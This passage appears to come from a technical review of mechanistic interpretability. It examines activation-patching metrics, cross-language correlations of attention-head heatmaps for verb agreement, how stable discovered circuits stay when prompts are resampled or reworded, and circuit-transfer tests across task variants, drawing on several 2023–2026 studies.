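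target-logit recovery = average of (patched logit − corrupted logit), for the clean answer

minimal-pair recovery = (Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted + ε)

In the second formula, Δ is the logit difference between the clean and the corrupted answer, averaged over prompts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the clean prompt calls for Spanish "habla" (he speaks) and the corrupted one for "hablo" (I speak). The two forms differ only in their endings, and in this made-up case three heads behave differently:

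| Run | Logit of "-a" | Logit of "-o" | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 6 | – | – |
| Corrupted | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Head P patched | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Head Q patched | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head R patched | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |

Head P raises the logits of both endings equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give a similar example for IOI, a head that boosts all names. Measuring only the right name's logit would pick up this head's effect, whereas taking a logit difference cancels it out. Head R shows a weakness of the logit difference. As Heimersheim and Nanda warn, a patch can improve it just by making the wrong answer less likely. Since the corrupted run favours the wrong answer, even a patch that damages the model indiscriminately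 can appear to help.

Minimal-pair recovery is undefined when both prompts have the same answer. Swedish uses "talar" for both "I speak" and "he speaks", so Δ is always zero. Gidi and colleagues therefore used target-logit recovery for every comparison that included a non-conjugating language. On Swedish prompts, this metric measures whether a head restores the model's confidence in "talar" after a change of pronoun, which may be unrelated to agreement.

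### Correlating the heatmaps

Each language's scores form a heatmap with one cell per head, arranged by layer. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute value of every cell and computed the Pearson correlation between two languages' heatmaps. They compared only heatmaps from the same model, contrast and patching direction. Under minimal-pair recovery, the correlation between conjugating languages averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

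| Contrast | Correlation in the two patching directions | Does the English verb change? |
|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | 0.69 and 0.63 | No |
| I / he | 0.60 and 0.64 | Yes |
| we / they | 0.52 and 0.50 | No |
| he / they | 0.54 and 0.56 | Yes |

Average similarity was positive in every row, and the paper's language-by-language results show that positive similarity was not confined to a few related languages. The overall average covers 11,622 comparisons, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same heatmaps. The 24 languages form 276 pairs for each direction and model, yet there are at most 1,152 heatmaps across all eight directions and six models.

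Just a few heads can also produce a high Pearson correlation. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 heads, if one head scores 1 in both languages and the other 999 have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation is 0.71, although the languages share only one important head. Gidi and colleagues found that cosine similarity gave much the same picture as Pearson, and that the IoU of the top 20 heads captured some of it. Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was noisier, possibly because most heads score near zero and their order is mostly random. They prefer Pearson partly because it separates strong from weak overlap most clearly, which is a reason not to read too much into the size of that separation.

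Absolute values hide opposite effects, just as they do in edge overlap scores. Suppose four heads score 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0 in Spanish and 0.5, −0.3, 0 and 0 in Finnish. The correlation of the absolute values is 1, but the correlation of the signed values is 0.49. Gidi and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted to compare where the important heads are, not the direction of their effects. Their result therefore supports the claim that the languages share important heads, but a claim that those heads do the same job in each language would also need the signed correlation.

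### How the metric changes the result

Conjugating languages were more similar and less variable when measured by minimal-pair recovery than by target-logit recovery. Gidi and colleagues infer that models share more circuitry across these languages for choosing an ending than for predicting the whole form in context.

The difference between the metrics is smaller than their formulas make it appear. The denominator in minimal-pair recovery is the same for every head in a heatmap, and multiplying a heatmap by a constant does not affect its correlation with another. The correlation therefore depends only on the change in the right ending's logit minus the change in the wrong ending's logit. This subtraction removes effects that move both logits together, like those of head P. The removed effects could be language-specific computation, as the paper proposes, or variation unrelated to the task.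 Correlating two heatmaps made from different prompts in the same language, once for each metric, would help distinguish these explanations. If target-logit heatmaps matched each other less well than minimal-pair recovery heatmaps even within Spanish, part of the difference in cross-language correlation would be noise.

The choice of metric can also determine whether a head is detected at all. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small on IOI, logit difference detected both negative name movers, but probability missed one. The probability of the original answer already averaged only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so a negative head could barely lower it further. Gidi and colleagues avoid this problem because both of their metrics use logits.

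### Does similarity follow the grammar?

Under target-logit recovery, the important heads were much more similar between two conjugating languages than between a conjugating and a non-conjugating one, in every model family. This partly addresses the worry that the correlations come from heads that are active on any text, because Swedish should then match Spanish about as well as Italian does. Ferrando and Voita found that some heads in Llama 2 7B that matter little in general text became important in Russian, Italian and Spanish. But heads for non-English text in general are unlikely to be the main explanation here, since they should also make Swedish and Chinese similar to the conjugating languages.

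A weak patching signal is harder to rule out as a cause of the low correlations. In a non-conjugating language, the correct answer is the same for both prompts, so changing the pronoun may have little effect for a patch to restore. Heatmaps of small effects are noisier, and noise lowers their correlation with other heatmaps. Non-conjugating languages also had fairly low similarity to each other. Gidi and colleagues take this as proof that the metric isn't just recovering a pattern common to all such languages, but noise would produce the same result. Three of the four non-conjugating languages are Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are so closely related that one would expect reliable heatmaps to look alike.

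In all six models, the English heatmaps were more similar to those of conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third person singular, where the English verb changes, than when it did not. The increase was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smaller in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Because both conditions use English, a fixed property of the language, such as the amount of English text in the training data, can't explain the difference.

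The choice of contrasts doesn't seem to explain it either. For conjugating languages, the average correlation is 0.59 both for the four directions in which the English verb changes and for the four in which it doesn't, which suggests that third-person contrasts are not simply more alike in every language. This check is not exact, because these figures use minimal-pair recovery while the English comparison uses target-logit recovery. Signal strength remains a possible explanation here too, because "I speak" and "you speak" have the same answer, just as in Swedish.

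Further experiments on 16 languages addressed other explanations. Similarity did not rise consistently with model size, and languages on which a model was similarly accurate could still differ in overlap. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on similarity. In BLOOM-1.7B, similarity tended to increase between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. This fits the idea that shared circuitry develops gradually, although heatmaps may also become less noisy as a model gets better at the task.

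### Attention roles

To find out what the important heads do, Gidi and colleagues measured where each one attends just before the model predicts the ending. They divided the attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. In conjugating languages, the top 20 heads gave the pronoun about 29% of their attention under either metric, compared with 18% in non-conjugating languages. For heads in the top 20 for two conjugating languages, the attention profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93.

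This figure covers only the heads that the languages share. Two languages with three of their top 20 heads in common could average 0.93 on those three while the other 17 in each language did something else. Interpreting the average therefore also requires knowing how many heads overlap.

The profiles are also very coarse, since each consists of three numbers that add up to 1, and "everything else" usually takes the largest share. In the paper's averages, conjugating languages have a profile of roughly 0.29, 0.02 and 0.69, and non-conjugating languages have one of 0.18, 0.06 and 0.76. Gidi and colleagues describe these as in stark contrast, but the two profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.97. Averages over many heads are smoother than the profiles of single heads, so these values aren't directly comparable with 0.93, but they show that a value above 0.9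 is easy to reach. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two different heads, or between the same head's profiles on unrelated tasks with the same prompt layout.

Attention profiles also can't show the sign of a head's effect, because a head that copies a token and a head that suppresses it can both attend to that token. Telling them apart requires testing what each head writes, as Zhang and colleagues did for IOI.

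### What heads alone leave out

Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one grammatical phenomenon, used artificial prompts, and analyzed only cases where the model succeeded. They also left out the MLP layers, which they say may read, transform or amplify the information the heads deliver.

Head heatmaps leave out the MLP layers, which is a serious omission for inflection. In the past-tense experiment, the late MLP layers were essential for choosing the English form but made almost no difference in Chinese, so the heatmaps would miss the largest difference between the languages. The same could happen with agreement if a model used the same heads to bring "third person singular" to the last token in Spanish and Finnish, then used different neurons to produce the ending in each language. The head heatmaps would match perfectly despite this difference.

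## How much circuits vary when only the sample or the wording changes

To interpret circuit overlap between conditions, researchers need to know how much a circuit changes when they draw new prompts from the same condition, or reword the prompts without changing the task. For example, suppose an English circuit and a French circuit have an IoU of 0.50. If circuits from two separate sets of English prompts also have an IoU of 0.50, the comparison gives no evidence of a difference between the languages.

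### New samples of the same prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sample of prompts used to find it. They first measured how much the effect of patching a single edge varies between prompts in GPT-2 small, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). This was often about 0.5 for true patching effects, so an effect that changed the score by 0.10 on average would have a standard deviation of 0.05. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded 1.

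Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. That error doesn't matter for an edge far above the cut-off, but two edges near the cut-off whose scores differ by 5% can easily swap ranks. The circuit then loses one edge and gains the other, even though neither edge's importance has changed.

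To see how much whole circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew prompts from a dataset at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had a new dataset of the same size. They did this 100 times and ran EAP-IG on every resample. A typical resample contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once, and any two resamples have about 40% of the original prompts in common. In separate experiments, they generated entirely new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Besides IOI and SVA, they used the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The mean IoUs between circuits were:

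| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
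| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The experiments probably produced circuits of different quality, which would explain two odd results in the averages. Paraphrasing the prompts appears to change a circuit less than resampling them does. The gap between the first two columns is also odd, because a new dataset should differ from the original at least as much as a bootstrap resample does. Méloux and colleagues also report circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.66 in the bootstrap experiment but only 0.15 with new datasets and 0.16 with paraphrases. The bootstrap IoU of 0.39 therefore comes from circuits that mostly failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how much a good circuit would vary.

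Many of these circuits were also tiny. The usual version of EAP-IG found a single edge for SVA in GPT-2 small, which makes an IoU of 1.00 much easier to reach. It found seven edges for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing one of them lowers the IoU to 6/8, or 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 5/9, or 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean IoU is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their own eight combinations of task and model, only the one with a one-edge circuit meets this threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much steadier circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. In each of four models, circuits from three different sets of prompts had IoUs between 0.8 and 1.0. Noise varies too much between circuits for a study of two languages to assume a typical level, so it has to measure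 its own.

### Changes to the method

Changing the method while keeping the prompts fixed can have an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of attribution patching on each task and compared every circuit with the most typical of the seven. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the most typical circuit had 28 edges. Another version, which took the median score over prompts instead of the sum and used different replacement activations, found a circuit with ten edges. The two circuits shared three edges, giving an IoU of 0.086.

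Some of the low scores come only from differences in circuit size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one version returned 448 edges, while the typical circuit had seven. The larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, so their IoU was 7/448, or 0.016, the highest value possible at those sizes.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several choices at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which gave them 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and only a few appeared in more than 80%. The most frequent edge ran from a late MLP layer to the output. This pattern fits a small stable core plus many edges that appear in only some circuits, a distinction that an unweighted IoU would miss. *CIRCUS* (2026) computes how often each edge appears over a range of settings and uses these frequencies to sort edges into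 core, contingent and noise. The frequencies still depend on which settings the researcher includes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger result, a guarantee that the circuit stays the same when a limited number of examples in the dataset change.

Circuits can also vary with how much the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Circuits could differ between languages for a similar reason, since swapping a name or a pronoun may disturb the input more in one language than in another, for example if the word takes up more tokens there.

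### A steadier way to score edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the averaging in EAP-IG, which gives the slope at every step between the two prompts the same weight, even if most of the change in an edge's activation happens in one step. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each step's slope by the change that occurs in that step, and then adds up the results:

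EAP-IG: total change × average slope

CEAP: change₁ · slope₁ + change₂ · slope₂ + … + changeₖ · slopeₖ

Wu and colleagues give an example with two edges whose effects on the score simply add up. Over three steps, the two edges behave like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1: change in activation | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | | | |
| Edge 1: slope | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
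| Edge 2: change in activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Edge 2: slope | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the change in edge 1 happens in the second step, where the score doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG spreads the change evenly over the steps, so it overestimates edge 1's effect and ranks it above edge 2. CEAP gets both effects right, but it is only guaranteed to do so when effects add up in this way, which is not generally true in a transformer.

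To test stability, Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts for each task and drew four subsamples of 1,000. They found a circuit from each subsample and computed the IoU for all six pairs, handling each template separately. The tests covered IOI, SVA and greater-than in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. A method that returned the same edges for every task would be perfectly stable, so faithfulness matters too. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but not consistently more so.

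### Templates that use different circuits

Some differences between circuits come from the model itself, so better scoring can't remove them. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 SVA prompts written in many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. A circuit found on a single prompt is bound to be noisy, but noise would also lower the overlap within the groups.

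The split may come from where each template puts the noun that determines the verb. In "The teachers that the parent", that noun is the last word, so the model can read its number at the position where it makes the prediction. In "The teacher from the parents", attention heads have to move the number from an earlier position. If this explains the split, the templates differ in the computation they require as well as in wording, and one would expect different circuits. One pair of prompts that Wu and colleagues examined fits this explanation. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had an IoU of only 0.13. When they ran the second prompt with the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the wrong verb form.

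Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also found template effects on other tasks and in Pythia-160M, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports template clusters for IOI using a different method. But the SVA result is compatible with a less pessimistic view. The circuits for the many templates fell into only two groups, so the circuit for a new template might well fall into one of them.

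Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, handle variation in wording by averaging the gradients from several paraphrases of each prompt before they rank the model's components. They assume that paraphrases share a signal about the task and differ only in noise. But if the model uses different circuits for different paraphrases, the average combines them, much as Rai and colleagues' mixed dataset produced one circuit with parts for addition and parts for entity binding.

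Another idea is to train models that have less room for separate circuits. Wu and colleagues tested this on transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained on code with most of the weights fixed at zero. The tasks were to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it and to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in Python. All circuits contained about 5% of the edges. As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the mean IoU between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the else/elif task.

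The overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose as well, to about the level found between templates of the quotation task, so the rise between templates doesn't necessarily mean that they are merging into one circuit. The sparser models may have fewer parts to choose from, so that each part serves more purposes. Results from the ordinary dense models don't support merging either. On the quotation task, their circuits overlapped more between templates (0.37 and 0.38) than those of any sparse model. Wu and colleagues also identify a dense and a sparse model with similar performance. Overlap between templates on quotations was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one, and on else/elif it was 0.39 in both.

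### Rewording instructions to a model that grades text

Feldhus and colleagues studied much larger models, and their results seem more reassuring at first. The models rated text from 1 to 5 on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

They first measured split-half overlap, the IoU between circuits found on two random halves of the same data, averaged over ten random splits. Across five models and five tasks, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 for the top 100 edges, while random sets of edges stayed below 0.07. Part of this variation comes from the amount of data. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuit for rating restaurant and business reviews had a split-half IoU of 0.22 with 145 prompt pairs and 0.47 with 500. A language with many prompts would therefore have a higher ceiling on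 measured overlap than a language with few.

The researchers then reworded the prompts and repeated the circuit search. A light rewording changed only the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". A heavier one also rephrased the question and renamed the field labels, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B". In Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, the top 200 edges before and after the light rewording had an IoU of 0.749, compared with a split-half ceiling of 0.65 to 0.70 and less than 0.05 for random circuits.

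It may seem strange that an overlap can exceed its ceiling. The reason is that each split-half circuit uses only half of the data, whereas the circuits for the original and reworded prompts can each use all of it. They presumably also use the same sentences, and so share much of the same sampling noise. In another analysis, Feldhus and colleagues estimate the reliability r of a full dataset from that of its halves with the Spearman–Brown formula:

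r(full) = 2 · r(half) / (1 + r(half))

The formula raises the ceiling here to between 0.79 and 0.82, slightly above 0.749. This estimate is rough because the formula was designed for correlations. A cleaner test would find one circuit using half of the sentences in the original wording, and the other using the remaining half in the new wording. Any drop below the split-half IoU would then be due to the wording.

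The other results are more mixed than the MNLI example. For the top 100 edges, the IoUs were:

| Model and task | Two halves of the same data | Original vs reworded instruction | Original vs renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
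| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. In four of the six rows, however, rewording lowered the overlap by 0.08 to 0.18 more than resampling did, even though the rewording comparison had the advantage of more data. Light rewording still seems to leave most of the top edges in place.

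Renaming the labels lowered the IoU by a further 0.11 to 0.28. Five of the six values in the last column fall between 0.24 and 0.49, the range this study found between circuits for different grading tasks. New labels and a rephrased question could therefore change the top edges about as much as asking the model to grade something else. Node IoU was higher, at 0.51 to 0.66. Feldhus and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses the same components, although nodes also overlap more by chance.

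### Why the two studies may disagree

Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some templates, while Feldhus and colleagues found substantial overlap after every rewording. The kind of rewording probably explains much of this difference. Feldhus and colleagues changed only the text around the sentences to be graded, while Wu and colleagues changed the grammar of the sentence itself, including the position of the decisive noun. Renaming the labels was a change somewhere between these two, and it produced an intermediate amount of overlap.

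The studies also looked for circuits in different ways. Feldhus and colleagues averaged edge scores over a hundred or more prompt pairs before choosing the top edges. Averaging would hide differences between individual prompts' circuits if both wordings had a similar mix of circuits. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, where such differences are visible. GPT-2 small is also far smaller and older than the instruction-tuned models in the grading study, which were trained on many more ways of asking for the same thing. Finding single-prompt circuits in Qwen2.5-7B with Wu and colleagues' SVA templates would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

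### When several circuits fit equally well

More data reduces sampling noise, but it can't single out one circuit if several in the model explain the behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if its parameters can have only one set of values, given the assumptions and enough data. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

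The 85 perfect circuits in Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network show that the "where" of an explanation can fail this standard. The "what" can fail it too. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two ways in which exactly one input is 1. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to look for the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms among the network's neurons. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several different sets of neurons.

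Suppose a language model has two heads, P and Q, that can each carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence. A search for the smallest circuit would return either A, P and C or A, Q and C. These circuits share two of their four distinct components, so their IoU is 0.5. If chance differences between samples determine which head is included, half of all comparisons between English samples will give an IoU of 1 and half will give 0.5. Méloux and colleagues found IoU distributions with more than one peak in GPT-2 small, although they note that a few edges near the cut-off could also produce this pattern.

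Feldhus and colleagues found that split-half IoU on MNLI was 0.65 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-27B, their largest model. They suggest that this kind of redundancy explains the drop, because the larger model can compute its judgment through several equivalent paths and the circuits found on each half of the data contain different ones. Noisier scores in the larger model would also lower the overlap, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as checking whether each half's circuit works without the edges found only in the other half's circuit.

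Sometimes a difference in edges has little practical effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Gemma-2-2B circuits from two random samples had an edge IoU of 0.58, yet the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The vectors average over many parts of the circuit, so they would be fairly stable even if some of the differing edges had different functions.

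Split-half overlap can reveal redundant circuits when the search picks between them at random, but not when it consistently picks the same one within each condition. If head P always scores slightly higher in English and head Q slightly higher in French, the split-half IoU is 1 in both languages and the IoU between them is always 0.5. This gap is well above the split-half noise, even though either head could perform the same function in either language. Such a gap shows that the ranking of components depends on the condition, but not that the model uses two mechanisms. Showing that would require at least testing whether the English circuit fails on French prompts.

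## Testing one condition's circuit on another condition

Circuit transfer helps to show whether low overlap between two circuits reflects different mechanisms or just different choices by the search.

### How the test works

To compare English and French on IOI, a researcher first finds a circuit in each language. The English circuit amounts to a list of edges, often called an edge mask because it marks every edge in the model as kept or ablated. The researcher then runs the French prompts through the model. Edges on the English list work as usual, while every other edge gets its activation from the corrupted French prompt. This gives the English circuit's faithfulness on French. The last step is to divide it by the French circuit's faithfulness on the same prompts:

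transfer from A to B = faithfulness of A's circuit on B / faithfulness of B's circuit on B

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on the clean French prompts and −3 on the corrupted ones. With only the French circuit intact, the difference is 2.4, so that circuit's faithfulness is (2.4 + 3)/6, or 0.90. With only the English circuit intact, the difference is 1.32, so its faithfulness is (1.32 + 3)/6, or 0.72. The transfer from English to French is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. Without the division, the score would penalise the English circuit for behaviour that even the French circuit fails to recover.

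Kisako and colleagues point out that the test transfers only the mask from one task to the other, not the activations. High transfer therefore doesn't show that the model encodes the two languages in the same way. Because the edges connect components rather than token positions, the English and French sentences can differ in length and word order.

### Why overlap is no substitute

The common warning against judging circuits by overlap comes from Hanna and colleagues. They took the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and looked for the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of its nodes. That EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For the greater-than task, the same method gave a circuit with a faithfulness of 51%. Part of the reason may be that the hand-found IOI circuit lists attention heads but no MLP layers. Circuits can also share nodes without sharing the edges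 between them.

They then compared nine tasks in GPT-2 small, using the smallest circuit they had found for each with at least 85% faithfulness. Transfer had a correlation of 0.86 with node IoU and 0.83 with edge IoU. These figures may overstate how well overlap predicts transfer in harder cases, because much of the correlation comes from easy ones. Circuits with almost nothing in common rarely transfer, and circuits for near-identical tasks usually do.

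Moderate node overlap was a poor predictor of how well one task's circuit worked on another task. The circuits for completing prompts like "Tirana, the capital of" with a country and prompts like "diamonds, and other" with a category had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.20 on the category task. Two versions of the greater-than task, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a similar node IoU of 0.64, and each version's circuit worked well on the other.

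IoU is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted both 0.61 and 0.20. Recall depends on direction, but Hanna and colleagues found that it overestimated the similarity of several pairs, including greater-than and the category task.

Circuit size explains part of the asymmetry. The category circuit was much larger than the others, and a circuit that keeps more edges is more likely to include those needed for another task. The category circuit was also moderately faithful on SVA and on a task about gender stereotypes. Size doesn't explain all of the asymmetry, because in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, the large circuits for the category task and a task about coloured objects did best on other tasks, but the large circuit for entity tracking did not.

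A single missing edge can make a circuit fail on another condition. Suppose the English and French circuits have 100 edges each and share 80. The French circuit includes the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, but the English circuit lacks it because the search underestimated its importance. The English circuit may then fail completely on French, even though it contains 80% of the French edges. If the 20 English edges missing from the French circuit are all minor, the French circuit would still do well on English. The number of shared edges is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

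### Variants of a single task

Rai and colleagues tested transfer between variants of the same task, which is closer to rewording. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion (continuing a repeated pattern of words). For example, IOI prompts could have two names or three, or could replace the names with labels like "Person X". They compared only pairs of variants that differed in one respect. Each circuit was the top 5% of edges, found with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and tested on 200 others. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do.

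Instead of dividing by the faithfulness of the target variant's own circuit, they subtracted:

shortfall from A to B = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts. To estimate how much, they drew two bootstrap resamples of a variant's test set and recorded how far its own circuit's faithfulness differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile as that variant's noise floor. The median floor was 0.056, and the range was 0.013 to 0.219. A transfer failed if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. The results for 136 pairs were:

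| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Edge IoU hardly distinguishes two-way transfer from one-way transfer, and it doesn't reliably predict whether a single pair of circuits will transfer. In Llama, the circuits for sums in digits ("10 + 50 =") and sums posed as questions in words had an IoU of 0.35, yet each circuit scored at most 0.03 below the other condition's own circuit on that condition's prompts. The circuits for IOI with names and with letter labels had a slightly higher IoU of 0.38, but neither transferred to the other condition.

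The clearest case of a circuit transferring in only one direction comes from entity binding. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and the model must then name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box. The last-box circuit scored 0.93 on last-box questions and 1.22 on first-box questions, well above the first-box circuit's 0.80. The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but its full results show 0.80.

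In Rai and colleagues' full results, the first-box circuit fell short by 0.05 to 0.30 for boxes two to seven, with no clear trend, and by 0.66 for the last box. This looks more like a sudden drop at the end of the list than the steady weakening with distance that they describe. The last pair comes immediately before the question, so perhaps the model can retrieve it differently.

### What the counts depend on

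Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs and 70 of the 86 one-way pairs, so the one-way total is less general than it seems. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways.

Some one-way results also reflect the quality of the circuits more than any difference between the variants. IOI prompts can mention the recipient first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") or the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). In GPT-2 small, the faithfulness scores were:

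| Circuit found on | Tested on recipient-first prompts | Tested on giver-first prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient-first prompts | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Giver-first prompts | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The recipient-first circuit's score drops by only 0.07 on giver-first prompts, but it counts as failing to transfer because the giver-first circuit scores much higher on them. The giver-first circuit counts as transferring despite a drop of 0.30 on recipient-first prompts, because it is compared there with the weak recipient-first circuit. Since the recipient-first circuit was mediocre on both kinds of prompts, its failure to transfer is poor evidence that the model uses a different mechanism for each word order.

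A low noise floor can also make a trivial difference count as a failure. For addition, the floors were between 0.013 and 0.031, and no borrowed circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five addition pairs count as one-way. The test counts only shortfalls as failures, so a large difference in the other direction passes. A Qwen circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, which means it produced nearly twice the model's own preference for the right answer, and this counts as a successful transfer.

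The floor accounts for noise from resampling the test prompts but not from finding the circuit again on new prompts, which can change many of its edges. A fairer comparison would find two circuits on separate samples of variant B and measure how far one falls short of the other on B's test prompts. Circuit A would then need to fall short by more than that.

### When neither circuit transfers

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for distinct mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, compared IOI prompts that used names with IOI prompts that used letter labels instead. Three more involved the last box in entity binding. The seventh, in Llama, compared IOI prompts with three names to IOI prompts with an extra sentence in the middle.

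Most of these failures were partial, and the borrowed circuit scored at least 0.56 in 12 of the 14 directions. With names and letter labels in Llama, the borrowed circuits scored 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.92 and 0.90 for the circuits found on those prompts. For the fourth and last boxes in Qwen, one of the two shortfalls was 0.059, barely above the floor of 0.053. By contrast, the addition and entity-binding circuits failed almost completely on each other's task. The seven pairs therefore look more like variants that share much of a mechanism, with some parts specific to each, than variants with entirely separate ones.

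The letter labels also change more than the vocabulary. Those prompts end with "gave a drink to Person", so the model predicts a letter after "Person" instead of a name after "to". Testing labels that don't need an extra word before the answer would show whether the failure comes from the labels or from the changed ending.

### Arithmetic in digits, in words and in other languages

Kisako and colleagues used both overlap and transfer to compare ten linguistic and arithmetic tasks in five models. Two of the tasks were the same calculation with different notation, as in "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". Another was to spell out an expression in words without calculating it. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, before dividing by the score of the target task's own circuit:

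| Circuit found on | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Spelling out | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
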